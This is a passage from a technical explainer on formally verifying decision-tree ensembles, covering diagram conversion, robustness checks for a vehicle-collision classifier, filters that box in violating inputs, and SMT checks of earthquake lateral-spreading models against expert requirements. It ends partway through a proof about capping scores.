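Murtovi and colleagues apply their checks to forests without expert rules, but the checks work for any diagram whose end nodes are classes, including one for a composed classifier.

Suppose an expert adds the rule "if y < 2, predict C" to the small forest. When y < 2, the forest alone predicts C if x < 5 but A if x ≥ 5, so it fails the first check with y < 2 as the precondition and C as the only permitted class. If the expert's diagram gives C a weight of 2, the composed classifier passes the check, which proves that the rule holds wherever y < 2.

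The equivalence check then compares the composed classifier with the original forest. They disagree in only one region, x ≥ 5 and y < 2, where the rule changed the prediction from A to C. The expert can now decide whether she wants this change. A disagreement outside the rule region would indicate a mistake in her diagram, such as a reversed test. To check only for such mistakes, she can add the precondition y ≥ 2, and the result should be a single "true".

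Together, the two checks also show when a weight is too small. Where x ≥ 5 and y < 2, A has two thirds of the votes and C has one third. A weight of 0.3 raises C to about 0.63, still below A's 0.67. The first check fails, and the equivalence check finds no difference from the forest, so the rule has no effect. With a weight of 0.4, the rule holds.

A rule can also have no effect because the forest already satisfies it. Murtovi shows a four-tree Iris forest that reduces to two tests. It predicts Setosa if the petal length is below 2.5 cm, and otherwise Versicolor or Virginica depending on whether the petal width is below 1.75 cm. Adding the rule "if the petal length is below 2.5 cm, predict Setosa" would not change any predictions. The rule may still be worth adding, because a retrained forest could violate it.

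Neither check can show whether the rule is correct. The list of disagreements also omits how often real inputs fall into each region, so the expert needs data to estimate how many predictions her rule will change.

### How large the diagrams become

In the worst case, converting n trees with up to k nodes each takes on the order of kⁿ steps, which grows exponentially with the number of trees. Removing contradictory paths often prevents this growth, as it did for Gossen and Steffen's 10,000 Iris trees.

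Even so, the final diagram can be larger than the forest. Murtovi and colleagues converted an Iris forest of 20 trees with 284 nodes into a diagram with 310 nodes that takes up to 19 tests to classify a flower. Retraining on the same data with other random seeds gave diagrams with between 138 and 519 nodes, an almost fourfold range, and the larger ones did not necessarily predict better.

A requirement that concerns only one class needs a much smaller diagram. The one that separates Setosa from the other two species in the 20-tree forest has 10 nodes. It uses five tests for a flower with petals 2.4 cm long and 1.8 cm wide, but the prediction follows from just two of the results, a petal width of at least 0.75 cm and a petal length below 2.45 cm. The forest predicts Setosa for every flower that meets these two conditions, and an expert can compare this statement directly with her own rule.

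On other data sets, Gossen and Steffen obtained very small diagrams from large forests. For tic-tac-toe, they turned 10,000 trees with 5.7 million nodes into a diagram with 1,529 nodes. For breast cancer, the diagram grew only from 3,501 to 3,760 nodes when they increased the forest from 100 to 10,000 trees. This is probably because these data sets allow few different tests. A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares with three possible states each, so later trees mostly repeat the tests of earlier ones. Gossen and Steffen warn that a large number of different tests could make the diagrams grow exponentially.

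### Faster conversion

The diagram that stores the vote counts takes up most of the memory. Murtovi measured 19 forests and found that it was up to 141 times as large as the final diagram. His first improvement is early stopping, which replaces a vote count with its winner as soon as the remaining trees can no longer change the result. Suppose a forest has 25 trees and the program has added 17 of them. With only eight votes left, the first class will win whether the counts are [14, 2, 1] or [15, 1, 1], so the program can merge the two end nodes.

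This simple version helps only after about half of the trees. A more precise version uses the path condition to determine which classes the remaining trees can still vote for. Suppose three trees test x < 3, x < 4 and x < 5, and each votes B for "yes" and A for "no". If the first tree votes B, x is below 3 and the other two must also vote B, so the program can stop after one tree. On average, this made the conversion 3.6 times as fast without changing any prediction.

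Another version estimates the winner from how often, in the training data, a class with a given number of votes at a given stage went on to win. This made the conversion about 52 times as fast, but the diagram no longer matched the forest on every input, and test accuracy fell by an average of 0.8%. A proof about such a diagram does not apply to the original forest, so anyone who relies on the proof has to use the diagram as the classifier.

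Murtovi's second method avoids the large intermediate diagram. The program follows a path through the first tree to a leaf, continues from the top of the second tree, and so on, keeping track of the votes and the path condition. It never enters a branch that contradicts the path condition. After the last tree it records the winner, and it merges identical parts as it goes.

Before entering a tree, the program can simplify it. If all the leaves that are still reachable predict the same class, the program replaces them with a single leaf and has to go through the remaining trees only once from there. On a data set called ring, with a forest of 25 trees, the basic method had not finished after 72 hours, while a version with simplification, early stopping and a rule for choosing the next tree took 7.4 seconds.

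The table shows six of the 19 forests, all with trees at most four levels deep. The times for the newer method include simplification and early stopping.

| Data set | Trees | Different tests | Time, Gossen and Steffen | Time, Murtovi | Nodes in Murtovi's diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xd6 | 100 | 9 | 0.16 s | 0.015 s | 65 |
| Iris | 100 | 94 | 4.1 s | 0.05 s | 1,734 |
| banknote | 100 | 614 | 151 s | 0.6 s | 46,417 |
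| ecoli | 100 | 379 | 7,568 s | 21 s | 848,456 |
| wine-recog | 25 | 152 | 5,246 s | 69 s | 6,293,801 |
| twonorm | 15 | 225 | 6,028 s | 170 s | 11,170,913 |

The number of trees does not predict the size of the diagram well. The largest diagram comes from a forest of only 15 trees with 465 nodes. Size also depends on the number of different tests and the number of features they are spread over. The banknote forest has four times as many tests as the wine forest but only 4 features instead of 13, so many more of its tests are linked and rule each other out. Nobody could read a diagram with 11 million nodes, but a program can still check it.

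Across the 19 forests, the newer method was on average 20 times as fast as the earlier method with exact early stopping, and its diagrams were about the same size. Murtovi also tried a competing method that builds the smallest possible equivalent decision tree, but it needed so much memory that it finished on only six forests.

The newer method does not keep the tests in a fixed order, so an expert cannot add her diagram afterwards with the usual lifted operations. Early stopping also discards the vote counts she would need to apply her weights. She can avoid both problems by placing her diagram before the first tree. If a rule gives its class 26 votes at the start, a forest of 25 trees cannot outvote it. The program can then stop immediately for inputs the rule covers and convert the forest only for the rest.

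### Boosted trees

Murtovi extended both methods to boosted trees. With two classes, the program can stop once the remaining scores cannot change the sign of the total. In his example with the scores 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, the second and third trees can lower the total by at most 0.3, so the prediction is certain to be positive after the first tree's 0.4.

With more than two classes, the program builds a diagram of total scores for each class, then compares the diagrams to find the class with the highest score. This is difficult for the older method because sums of scores rarely coincide the way whole-number vote counts often do, so the program can merge few parts of the diagram. Comparing the classes also produces many contradictory paths, and the older method has to build these before it can remove them.

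Murtovi tested ten boosted models with 50 trees per class. For a three-class thyroid data set, the older method took 4,062 seconds, or 2,719 with early stopping, while the newer one took 1.1 seconds and produced a diagram with 128,834 nodes. For ecoli, the time with early stopping fell from 798 to 0.7 seconds. The average speedup over the ten models was 52-fold.

When conversion takes seconds or minutes, it is practical to repeat the checks after each retraining. The same diagram can also be used to answer many questions, whereas methods that use a logic solver start again with each one. In Murtovi's tests on random forests, finding a smallest sufficient set of features for a prediction was on average 7,314 times as fast with the finished diagram as with a solver, excluding conversion time. However, the test models were fairly small, and the worst case is still exponential. If an ensemble's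 diagram would be too large to build, a solver can work on the trees directly.

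## Collision detection: proving a forest safe and filtering the inputs where proof fails

Forest GUMP merges a forest into one diagram before checking it. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani instead check the separate trees with their tool VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles). Törnblom works for the aerospace company Saab, and they wanted proofs that engineers could use when arguing that a system is safe. Their main test case was a classifier that predicts whether two moving vehicles will collide.

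The vehicles follow curved paths at different speeds. The classifier's six inputs describe the distance between the vehicles, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and how fast each vehicle is turning. A simulator generated 30,000 training examples and 3,000 test cases. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained random forests and boosted ensembles of 20 or 25 trees, with maximum depths between 5 and 20.

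They checked two properties. For robustness, they drew a box around each test case by letting every input vary by up to 0.05, which is 5% of the range for most inputs. The classifier had to give the correct answer everywhere in the box. For plausibility of range, every predicted probability had to lie between 0 and 1.

### A fast bound and an exact search

VoTE has a fast method for bounding an ensemble's output. It adds up the smallest leaf value from each tree to get a lower bound, and the largest from each tree to get an upper bound. The running time grows linearly with the number of leaves.

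The limits can be too wide. Suppose one tree returns 1 if x < 3 and otherwise 0, and another returns 1 if x ≥ 5 and otherwise 0. The fast method gives an upper limit of 2, but the sum never exceeds 1 because x can't be both below 3 and at least 5. If the limits satisfy the requirement, they prove it. If they don't, the requirement may still hold, so VoTE starts an exact search.

The exact search goes through the trees one after another, as Murtovi's newer conversion method does, and abandons a route as soon as its box of possible inputs is empty. For each complete route, one check covers every input in the box. Twenty trees of depth 10 can have 2²⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, but most are impossible when the trees test the same few features. When a box is divided, VoTE also searches the smaller part first, which finds empty boxes sooner and made the forest checks 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast.

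All the random forests passed the range check within a fraction of a second, as expected, since they average probabilities. The boosted ensembles also passed, but they needed the exact search, which took between 2 seconds and almost two and a half hours. The range check is a weak requirement, because the softmax function that turns a boosted model's class scores into probabilities always returns values between 0 and 1.

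The fast bound can also be wrong for such models, because it is valid only if raising the scores never lowers an output. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani assume that softmax meets this condition, but raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. If two classes can each score 0 or 1, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.5 at both the lowest scores, (0, 0), and the highest, (1, 1), so the bound implies that the probability is always 0.5. At (1, 0), however, it is 0.73. Applying the bound to the scores before softmax avoids the problem. The collision results for boosted trees do not depend on the fast bound, because they come from the exact search.

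### How many cases were robust

The table gives the robustness results for four of the twelve ensembles. The times cover all 3,000 test cases.

| Ensemble | Trees | Maximum depth | Accuracy | Cases proved robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 20 | 10 | 90.4% | 48.9% | 56 s |
| Random forest | 25 | 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 2,520 s |
| Boosted trees | 20 | 5 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 s |
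| Boosted trees | 25 | 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 511 s |

Deeper trees were more accurate but less robust. Because the search is exact, every failure means the box contains at least one input with a wrong or changed prediction. But a failure is not always a fault. If two vehicles narrowly miss each other, a change of 5% may cause a collision, and a perfect classifier would then change its prediction. The study does not separate these cases from errors.

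Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani then added 25 slightly perturbed copies of each training example. The share of robust cases for the 20-tree forest of depth 10 rose from 48.9% to 59.4%, while its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 89.3%. Checking also slowed, from 42 minutes to nearly 15 hours for the largest forest, probably because the additional data made more of its branches grow to full depth. The copies kept the original labels, some of which must be wrong for vehicles that almost collide.

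Each proof covers only the box around one test case, so for a new pair of vehicles the percentages are statistical estimates. However, a system could run the check on every new input, since checking 3,000 cases took only about a second with the smallest boosted ensemble. It could then send any input whose prediction varies within its box to a simpler, hand-written procedure. With that ensemble, about half the inputs would go there.

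The method worked much less well on images of handwritten digits, which have 784 inputs. With so many inputs, the trees share few features, so few combinations of leaves are impossible. With trees of depth 10, VoTE could list all the combinations for four trees but had not finished with five after 72 hours. Robustness checks were feasible only when the disturbance was limited to a window of 5 by 5 pixels at a time. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore describe VoTE as practical for data with few inputs and up to 25 trees of depth up to 20.

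### Why exact checking is hard

A better program cannot remove this difficulty entirely. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) that finding an input for which a tree ensemble gives a positive score is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Their proof translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. For m clauses, the proof builds m trees:

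1. Each tree tests the three variables of one clause.
2. The single path on which the clause is false ends in a leaf with the value −m.
3. All other leaves have the value 1.

If every clause is true, the trees' outputs add up to m. If at least one is false, the total is at most (m − 1) − m = −1. So the ensemble can give a positive score only if the clauses can all be true together. A program that could quickly decide whether any given ensemble can give a positive score would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

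The ensembles in this proof may have very many features. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the problem is easier when there are few. For K trees with up to n leaves each and d features, the time for an exact check grows no faster than the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, nᴷ is about 10⁹⁰, while (2Kn)ᵈ is about 2.6 million for two features and about 10¹⁹ for six. These are worst-case limits, and real ensembles often need far less time.

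Chen and colleagues also provide an algorithm for cases where an exact answer takes too long. It calculates a disturbance size that is certain not to change the prediction, though the true limit may be larger. The guarantee remains valid even if one stops the algorithm early. On a boosted ensemble of 200 trees for handwritten digits, it took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with around 10 minutes for an exact method.

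### Larger ensembles since 2019

*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes a version of VoTE that combines the fast bound with the exact search. It first calculates the bound for the whole region of interest. If that neither proves nor disproves the requirement, VoTE divides the region along the boxes of one tree and calculates a bound for each part. It considers further trees only for the parts still undecided.

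This version also needs little memory. On a digit-recognition forest of 75 trees, it used 68 megabytes. Silva, the tool that Ranzato and Zanella (2020) present in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, used about 51,000. VoTE was only 1.2 times as fast as Silva, but its low memory use made it easy to run on many processor cores at once. With 32 cores, the check took 5 minutes instead of 131. VoTE gave up on an image after 60 seconds, which left 84 images undecided with one core and 95 with 32.

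Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also used the new version to check boosted ensembles of 200 trees for a prototype that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They had ten requirements for the prototype and replaced every training example that violated any of them. All the ensembles were more than 95% accurate, yet 7 of the 175 checks found a violation. Most checks took about a second per ensemble, and the slowest took about ten minutes.

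Forest size is still the main obstacle to proving a forest safe. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured how long it takes to check the robustness of forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. The time grew roughly exponentially with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made the check at least 10 times as fast, and in some cases more than 1,000 times as fast.

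Gerlach and colleagues also compared eight training methods on six data sets. Checking a model took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and ordinary forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees. Since they tuned the size of each model separately, it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the type of ensemble. The fastest methods for training robust forests produced models that took 10 to 100 times as long to check as to train.

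### Drawing boxes around the violations

When a check finds a violation, it returns one bad input, but an engineer also needs to know where the others are. *Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) presents a method developed at Hitachi that encloses all the violations in boxes. A filter in front of the model then sends any input inside a box to separate software, which may use a hand-written rule or refuse to answer.

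Suppose a model predicts house prices, in thousands, from the floor area and the age of the house. It adds up three trees:

- Tree 1 returns 200 if the house is less than 60 years old, and otherwise 100.
- Tree 2 returns −60 if the area is below 40 m², and otherwise 0.
- Tree 3 returns −60 if the house is more than 80 years old and smaller than 70 m², and otherwise 0.

The model must predict a price above 50 for every house of 20 to 120 m² that is up to 100 years old.

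| | Under 60 years | 60 to 80 years | Over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 m² | 140 | **40** | **−20** |
| 40 to under 70 m² | 200 | 100 | **40** |
| 70 m² or more | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The three prices in bold violate the requirement. With hundreds of trees, nobody could write out such a table, so Sato and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver receives the trees, the permitted range of inputs and the negation of the requirement. If it proves that no solution exists, the requirement holds. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses the same approach for physical rules about earthquakes.

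In the example, the method could proceed as follows, with steps of 10 m² and 10 years:

1. The solver finds a violation, say a 70-year-old house of 30 m². This point is the starting box.
2. The method tries to extend the box by one step in each direction. It keeps an extension if the solver finds a violation in the added strip. After one round, the box covers 20 to 40 m² and 60 to 80 years.
3. In the second round, the strip from 40 to 50 m² contains no violation, so the method records it as safe and does not add it. The box does grow to 90 years.
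4. The strip from 40 to 50 m² now includes houses over 80 years old, some of which violate the requirement, so the method adds it after all. The box stops growing at 20 to 70 m² and 60 to 100 years.
5. The box contains some acceptable predictions, for houses of 40 to 70 m² that are 60 to 80 years old. The method cuts the box along the edges of the strip it recorded as safe and discards any piece without a violation. Two boxes remain. One covers 20 to 40 m² and 60 to 80 years, and the other covers 20 to 70 m² and 80 to 100 years.
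6. The solver looks for a violation outside the original box. It finds none, so the search is complete.

The cuts reduce the filtered area by 30%. The reduction depends on their order, so the method tries several random orders and keeps the one that leaves the smallest boxes.

Sato and colleagues tested the method on a boosted ensemble of 100 trees that predicts house prices from seven features. A 1.5-second check with one solver run proved that the predicted price is always below 10 million. The requirement that it is always above 50,000 failed, and enclosing the violations in two boxes took 1,097 solver runs and 12 minutes. A third requirement, that the predicted price is at least 500,000 for any house with a living area of at least 7,000, also failed. The method found one large box in 18 minutes and reduced its volume by 26%. Sato and colleagues do not report how many real houses fall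 into the boxes, so it is unknown how many predictions the filter would take away from the model.

They consider the method practical for fewer than about 200 trees with a depth below 5. Increasing the depth from 3 to 4 raised the time for the third requirement from 18 minutes to almost 5 hours, and depth 5 took about 70 hours. Coarser settings save time but produce larger boxes. For the lower price limit and 180 trees, the coarser settings cut the time from 23.5 to 7.6 hours but almost tripled the total volume of the boxes.

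### What the filter guarantees

If the search is complete, every input in the stated domain either lies in a box or gets a prediction that satisfies the requirement. The system then satisfies the requirement for all of them, provided the fallback does too. A hand-written fallback rule of 2,000 per square metre would fail, because it prices a 20 m² house at 40,000. At 3,000 per square metre, the lowest price is 60,000. The filter must also catch inputs outside the domain, such as a 130 m² house, because the solver never checked them.

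An interrupted search loses this guarantee. If it stops after the first round in the example, the only box covers 20 to 40 m² and 60 to 80 years, so a 90-year-old house of 50 m² passes the filter and the model prices it at 40,000. Sato and colleagues suggest using the incomplete boxes to find additional training data. One could also reverse the filter, so that the model receives only inputs from regions the solver has proved safe. This would preserve the guarantee even after an interruption, but send more inputs to the fallback.

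Like any proof about a trained model, the boxes are no longer valid once the model is retrained. If retraining moves tree 2's threshold from 40 to 45 m², the model will price a 70-year-old house of 42 m² at 40,000, and the old filter will let it through. Sato and colleagues warn that retraining on known violations can remove them but create new ones elsewhere. Another method, from Matsunaga and Yoshimura's *Formal Verification and Summarization of Results for Tree Ensemble Models*, lists all the violations and summarises the regions where they occur, but its results would also need updating for a new model.

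A simpler way to enforce a pointwise requirement like this one is to run the model, check the predicted price, and use the fallback if the price is 50,000 or less. This method uses the fallback only for actual violations, needs no solver and still works after retraining. Sato and colleagues prefer the input filter because it acts before the model runs, which matters when a system has to respond quickly. Engineers can also use the boxes to see where the model fails before deployment, whereas an output check detects a violation only when such an input arrives.

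## Earthquake ground movement: four expert requirements tested on trained ensembles

The house-price requirement set a limit on each prediction separately. Engineers often also know which way a prediction should move, for example that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk of earthquake damage. Krishna Kumar of the University of Texas at Austin used an SMT solver to check both kinds of requirement in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (March 2026). He also measured how much accuracy the models lost when trained to respect such knowledge.

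The models predict lateral spreading, which occurs when strong shaking makes loose, wet sand behave like a liquid and the ground slides sideways towards a river bank or another open edge (a free face). The movement breaks buried pipes and damages bridge foundations. Durante and Rathje (2021), in *An exploration of the use of machine learning to predict lateral spreading*, compiled the data from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. A site counts as spreading if it moved by more than 0.3 m, because remote sensing could not distinguish smaller movements from none. Of the 7,291 sites, 3,055 spread and 4,236 did not.

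Kumar's models use four features of each site:

- w, the depth of the groundwater, from 0.37 to 6.05 m
- d, the distance to the nearest free face, from 0 to 3.29 km
- s, the slope of the ground, from 0 to 10.9%
- p, the peak ground acceleration, which measures the strength of the shaking, from 0.33 to 0.57 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity)

He trained on 5,832 sites and tested on the other 1,459. The course notebook *Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM)* splits the same data into parts of the same sizes, and 844 of its test sites had no spreading. A model that always predicts "no spreading" would therefore be right about 58% of the time.

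### Learning the effect of shaking backwards

An earlier model had learned to treat strong shaking as making spreading less likely. In *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024) trained a boosted ensemble with the software XGBoost on 6,505 of the Christchurch sites, with elevation as a fifth feature. The model was 84.2% accurate. They examined it with SHAP, which divides a prediction's score among the features. At one site, shaking of 0.532 g lowered the score by 2.05.

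The model had learned this from the data. Of the training sites with shaking above 0.52 g, 83% had not spread. Many of these sites are on higher ground, further from the river. The data also contain little information about the effect of shaking, since they all come from one earthquake. According to *Exploratory Data Analysis (EDA) for Liquefaction Assessment*, another notebook from the same course, half of the sites had shaking between 0.41 and 0.47 g, and the correlation between shaking and spreading is only 0.07. Hsiao and colleagues added soil measurements, but the model still got the direction of the effect of shaking wrong, and accuracy fell slightly to 82.8%.

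Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) next tried to correct a model by hand in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. They used an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a boosted ensemble in which each tree tests only one feature or one pair of features. The trees for one feature add up to a curve, and those for a pair add up to a table. The score is a constant plus one value from each curve and table, so an expert can inspect and change the parts.

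The curve for shaking lowered the score below 0.42 g, raised it between about 0.42 and 0.51 g, and lowered it strongly above that. Hsiao and colleagues selected the parts they considered physically plausible and fitted an S-shaped curve to them, c / (1 + exp(−a(p − b))) + d₀. With positive a and c, the fitted curve can only rise as the shaking, p, increases. They replaced the groundwater curve with a similar one that falls with depth, and the distance curve with a single step.

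They also corrected the three tables that pair these features. For each table, they added the two new curves together and rescaled the sum to the original table's range. They then replaced only the cells where the two versions differed by more than 40% of that range. In the table for groundwater and shaking, this changed about 12% of the 900 cells.

Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.0% in the study, though Kumar's later paper puts the loss at about 10 points. The edits corrected 56 predictions on the test sites but made 109 correct ones wrong, 78 of them false alarms. One false alarm was at a site 90 m from the river with shaking of 0.52 g, where the ground had not spread. The original model predicted this site correctly because its table for distance and shaking lowered the score by 3.7, which makes no physical sense. In the edited model, the same table raised the score by 3.2. Hsiao and colleagues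 suspect that a factor missing from the model, such as soil type, protected the site.

The edited shaking curve can only rise, but the total score may still fall. Most cells in the corrected tables kept their old values. Hsiao and colleagues also didn't change the table for elevation and shaking, which influenced the original model's predictions more than any other part. Checking whether the whole model meets a requirement requires checking all its parts together.

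### Four requirements in words and formulas

Let f(w, d, s, p) be a model's score, the logarithm of the odds of spreading. The model predicts spreading if f is above 0, which corresponds to a probability above 50%. Kumar wrote down four requirements:

| | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | Never predict spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 m. | w > 5 ⇒ f(w, d, s, p) ≤ 0 |
| B | Stronger shaking never lowers the score. | p₁ ≤ p₂ ⇒ f(w, d, s, p₁) ≤ f(w, d, s, p₂) |
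| C | Never predict spreading far from a free face under weak shaking. | d > 2.5 and p < 0.35 ⇒ f(w, d, s, p) ≤ 0 |
| D | Never predict spreading under the conditions of C if the ground is also flat. | s < 0.1 and d > 2.5 and p < 0.35 ⇒ f(w, d, s, p) ≤ 0 |

A, C and D are pointwise properties, while B is relational because it compares two inputs that differ only in shaking. Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D. Kumar included D to see whether a model that fails C also fails in the clearest cases.

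Each requirement must hold for every combination of values in a domain that covers all but two of the 7,291 sites. The proofs do not apply to values outside this domain, such as shaking of 0.7 g.

### How the solver decides

Kumar translates each tree into nested "if-then-else" expressions, adds them up and asks the solver for an input that violates the requirement. His worked example has two trees:

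- Tree 1 tests the groundwater first. If w < 2.5, it returns 0.3 for p < 0.42 and 0.5 for stronger shaking. If w is 2.5 or more, it returns −0.1 and 0.05 instead.
- Tree 2 returns 0.2 if d < 1, and otherwise −0.3.

To check A, the solver looks for an input with w > 5 and a total above 0. At such depths, tree 1 can only return −0.1 or 0.05. With p = 0.45 and d = 0.5, the total is 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so A fails.

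The other three requirements hold for these two trees. Under the conditions of C, tree 2 returns −0.3 and tree 1 at most 0.3. The total can reach 0 but not exceed it, so C holds, and D holds with it. B holds because tree 1's value rises with p at every depth and tree 2 does not use p.

The real XGBoost model has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves, and the solver found a violation of each requirement within a second. An EBM's curves and tables also become if-then-else expressions, but far more of them, about 23,400 for the six pair tables alone, and the slowest check took 22 minutes. Rounding matters because many violations lie right next to a threshold. XGBoost stores numbers with limited precision, so Kumar gave the solver the same rounded values and ran every violation it found through the actual model.

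Checking B directly requires two copies of the model, one for each level of shaking. This check took 480 seconds for an XGBoost model that satisfies B. Kumar's faster method checks the trees one by one. If no tree's value falls as the shaking increases, the sum of the values cannot fall either. All 100 checks together took 0.6 seconds.

This shortcut can prove B but not refute it, because a larger rise in one tree may offset a fall in another. The same applies to the parts of an EBM. Kumar counts 272 places where the unconstrained EBM's shaking curve falls, which alone would not prove a violation. But he also varied the shaking on 120 sampled profiles while holding everything else fixed, and with the unconstrained EBMs the score fell somewhere on 116 of those profiles.

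### What the models satisfied

Kumar trained some models without restrictions and others with monotone constraints. A monotone constraint makes the training algorithm reject any split that would move the score in the wrong direction as a chosen feature increases. He fully checked five models:

| Model | Features with a monotone constraint | A | B | C | D | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
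| XGBoost | none | fails | fails | fails | fails | 82.5% |
| XGBoost | groundwater, distance, shaking | fails | holds | fails | fails | 69.3% |
| EBM | none | fails | fails | fails | fails | 80.1% |
| EBM | shaking | fails | holds | fails | fails | 70.5% |
| EBM | all four | fails | holds | holds | holds | 67.2% |

Some violations are borderline, such as the unconstrained XGBoost model's 54% probability of spreading at 2.501 km and 0.33 g, just inside the region C covers. Others are clear, such as the same model's 91% probability for a site with groundwater at 5.65 m. That model violated A at every limit Kumar tried between 3 and 6 m. The unconstrained EBM gives an 84% probability of spreading where the groundwater is at 5 m and the free face is only 5 m away.

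Monotone constraints cannot guarantee A because they control the direction of a feature's effect, not the level of the score. They keep the score from rising as the groundwater gets deeper, but they don't force it below 0 by 5 m. The constrained XGBoost model still predicts spreading for a site 11 m from a free face with groundwater at 5.014 m.

For the same reason, they cannot guarantee C or D. The fully constrained EBM satisfies both, but retraining with the same constraints could produce a model that violates one or both.

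The solver found that this model violates A at a site with a groundwater depth of 5.003 m, a distance of 3 m to a free face, a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g. The score there is 0.012 and the probability 50.3%, which Kumar describes as a thin margin. However, the solver returns any violation it finds, not necessarily the worst. If the score is monotone in all four features, it must be at least as high on the steepest slope under the strongest shaking, and may be much higher. A could then be checked without a solver, because the highest score in the region would be at a single corner, with groundwater just deeper than 5 m, no distance to the free face, the steepest slope and the strongest shaking. If the score there is at most 0, A holds. C and D can be checked at similar corners.

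### The loss of accuracy

The constraints removed more than half of the XGBoost model's gain over always answering "no spreading", which is right 58% of the time. The unconstrained model beats that baseline by about 25 points and the constrained one by about 11. All four constraints together lowered the EBM's accuracy by 12.9 points, and constraining it on shaking alone lowered it by 9.6.

Kumar then trained 33 variants with different tree depths, numbers of trees and numbers of pair tables. For this comparison he measured only requirement B, on the 120 sampled profiles.

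| Models | Variants | Test accuracy | Profiles where B held |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 12 | 74.0–84.2% | 0% |
| XGBoost, monotone | 12 | 68.3–70.0% | 100% |
| EBM, unconstrained | 4 | 74.6–80.1% | 3.3% |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | 4 | 67.9–70.5% | 100% |
| EBM, fully constrained | 1 | 67.2% | 100% |

No variant is both more than 80% accurate and compliant with all four requirements. Every model above 80% accuracy fails requirement B, so this holds regardless of how the variants would have done on A, C and D.

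Some of the lost accuracy may have been of little use for predicting ground movement in other earthquakes. Shaking varied gradually across the city, so a model can use a narrow range of shaking values to identify a district. Hsiao and colleagues found one such cluster on the map, where shaking was 0.43 to 0.47 g, elevation was above 3 m, and the ground had spread at 77% of the training sites. A model that learns "spreading is common at 0.45 g" does well on randomly chosen test sites because many of them lie in the same districts as the training sites. In the next earthquake, different districts would experience 0.45 g. Nobody has tested the constrained and unconstrained models on a second earthquake, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gap would remain.

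### Violations that tests and explanations miss

To compare the solver with ordinary testing, Kumar ran the unconstrained XGBoost model on a regular grid of inputs. With 200 values per feature, the grid had 1.6 billion points, of which 32.6 million lay in the region of C. None of these points violated C, but the solver found a violation in 0.19 seconds.

The grid missed the violations because they occupy a thin strip, between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face and with a slope below 0.05%. The grid's distances are about 17 m apart and skip from 2.496 to 2.513 km. A real site is unlikely to fall in this strip, so this kind of violation matters little in practice, but checking the grid could not have ruled out other kinds.

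SHAP did not reveal the violations of A either. For the site with groundwater at 5.65 m and a 91% probability of spreading, it attributes +1.67 of the score to the distance of 1.21 km, +0.61 to the shaking, +0.52 to the slope and, last, −0.12 to groundwater. An engineer reading this list would see three plausible reasons for spreading and no sign of a problem.

The list correctly describes how the model reached its score. But groundwater at this depth should have outweighed everything else, and SHAP has no information about what should happen. An engineer who had requirement A in mind would notice the violation without SHAP by comparing the depth with the prediction, and a program can make the same comparison for every prediction.

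### Capping the score

Kumar mentions limiting the model's output after training as a possible extension, but he did not test it. The effects described below are derived from his formulas and are not findings of his study.

Let R be the region of a rule that forbids predicting spreading. The capped model has the score

h(x) = min(f(x), 0) if x is in R, and h(x) = f(x) otherwise.

Inside R, the score can no longer exceed 0, so the model never predicts spreading there. One cap for w > 5 enforces A, and another for d > 2.5 and p < 0.35 enforces C and D. Both caps work for any model, constrained or not, and still work after retraining. They also apply outside the domain that the solver checked, for example to groundwater at 8 m.

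A cap cannot repair a violation of B. In one of Kumar's examples, the unconstrained XGBoost score falls by 0.15 when the shaking increases from 0.42 to 0.52 g. Suppose it falls from 0.50 to 0.35. The second score is wrong only because the first is higher, and the cap has no access to the first. The expert could replace the model's scores at all levels of shaking with her own, but then the model would contribute nothing. To correct the scores and still use the model, a program would have to compare the model's scores at several levels of shaking.

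### When a cap preserves monotonicity

If training has already ensured B, a cap must not break it. The cap preserves monotonicity in shaking if, whenever the region R contains a site at some level of shaking, it also contains that site at every weaker level.

To prove this, take two inputs that differ only in shaking, x₁ with the weaker and x₂ with the stronger, and assume f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂). There are four cases:

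1. Both are outside R. The scores do not change, so h(x₁) ≤ h(x₂).
2. Both are inside R. Then h(x₁) = min(f(x₁), 0) ≤ min(f(x₂), 0) = h(x₂), because capping two numbers at the same value never reverses their order.
3. Only x₁ is inside R. Then h(x₁) = min(f(x₁), 0) ≤ f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂) = h(x₂).
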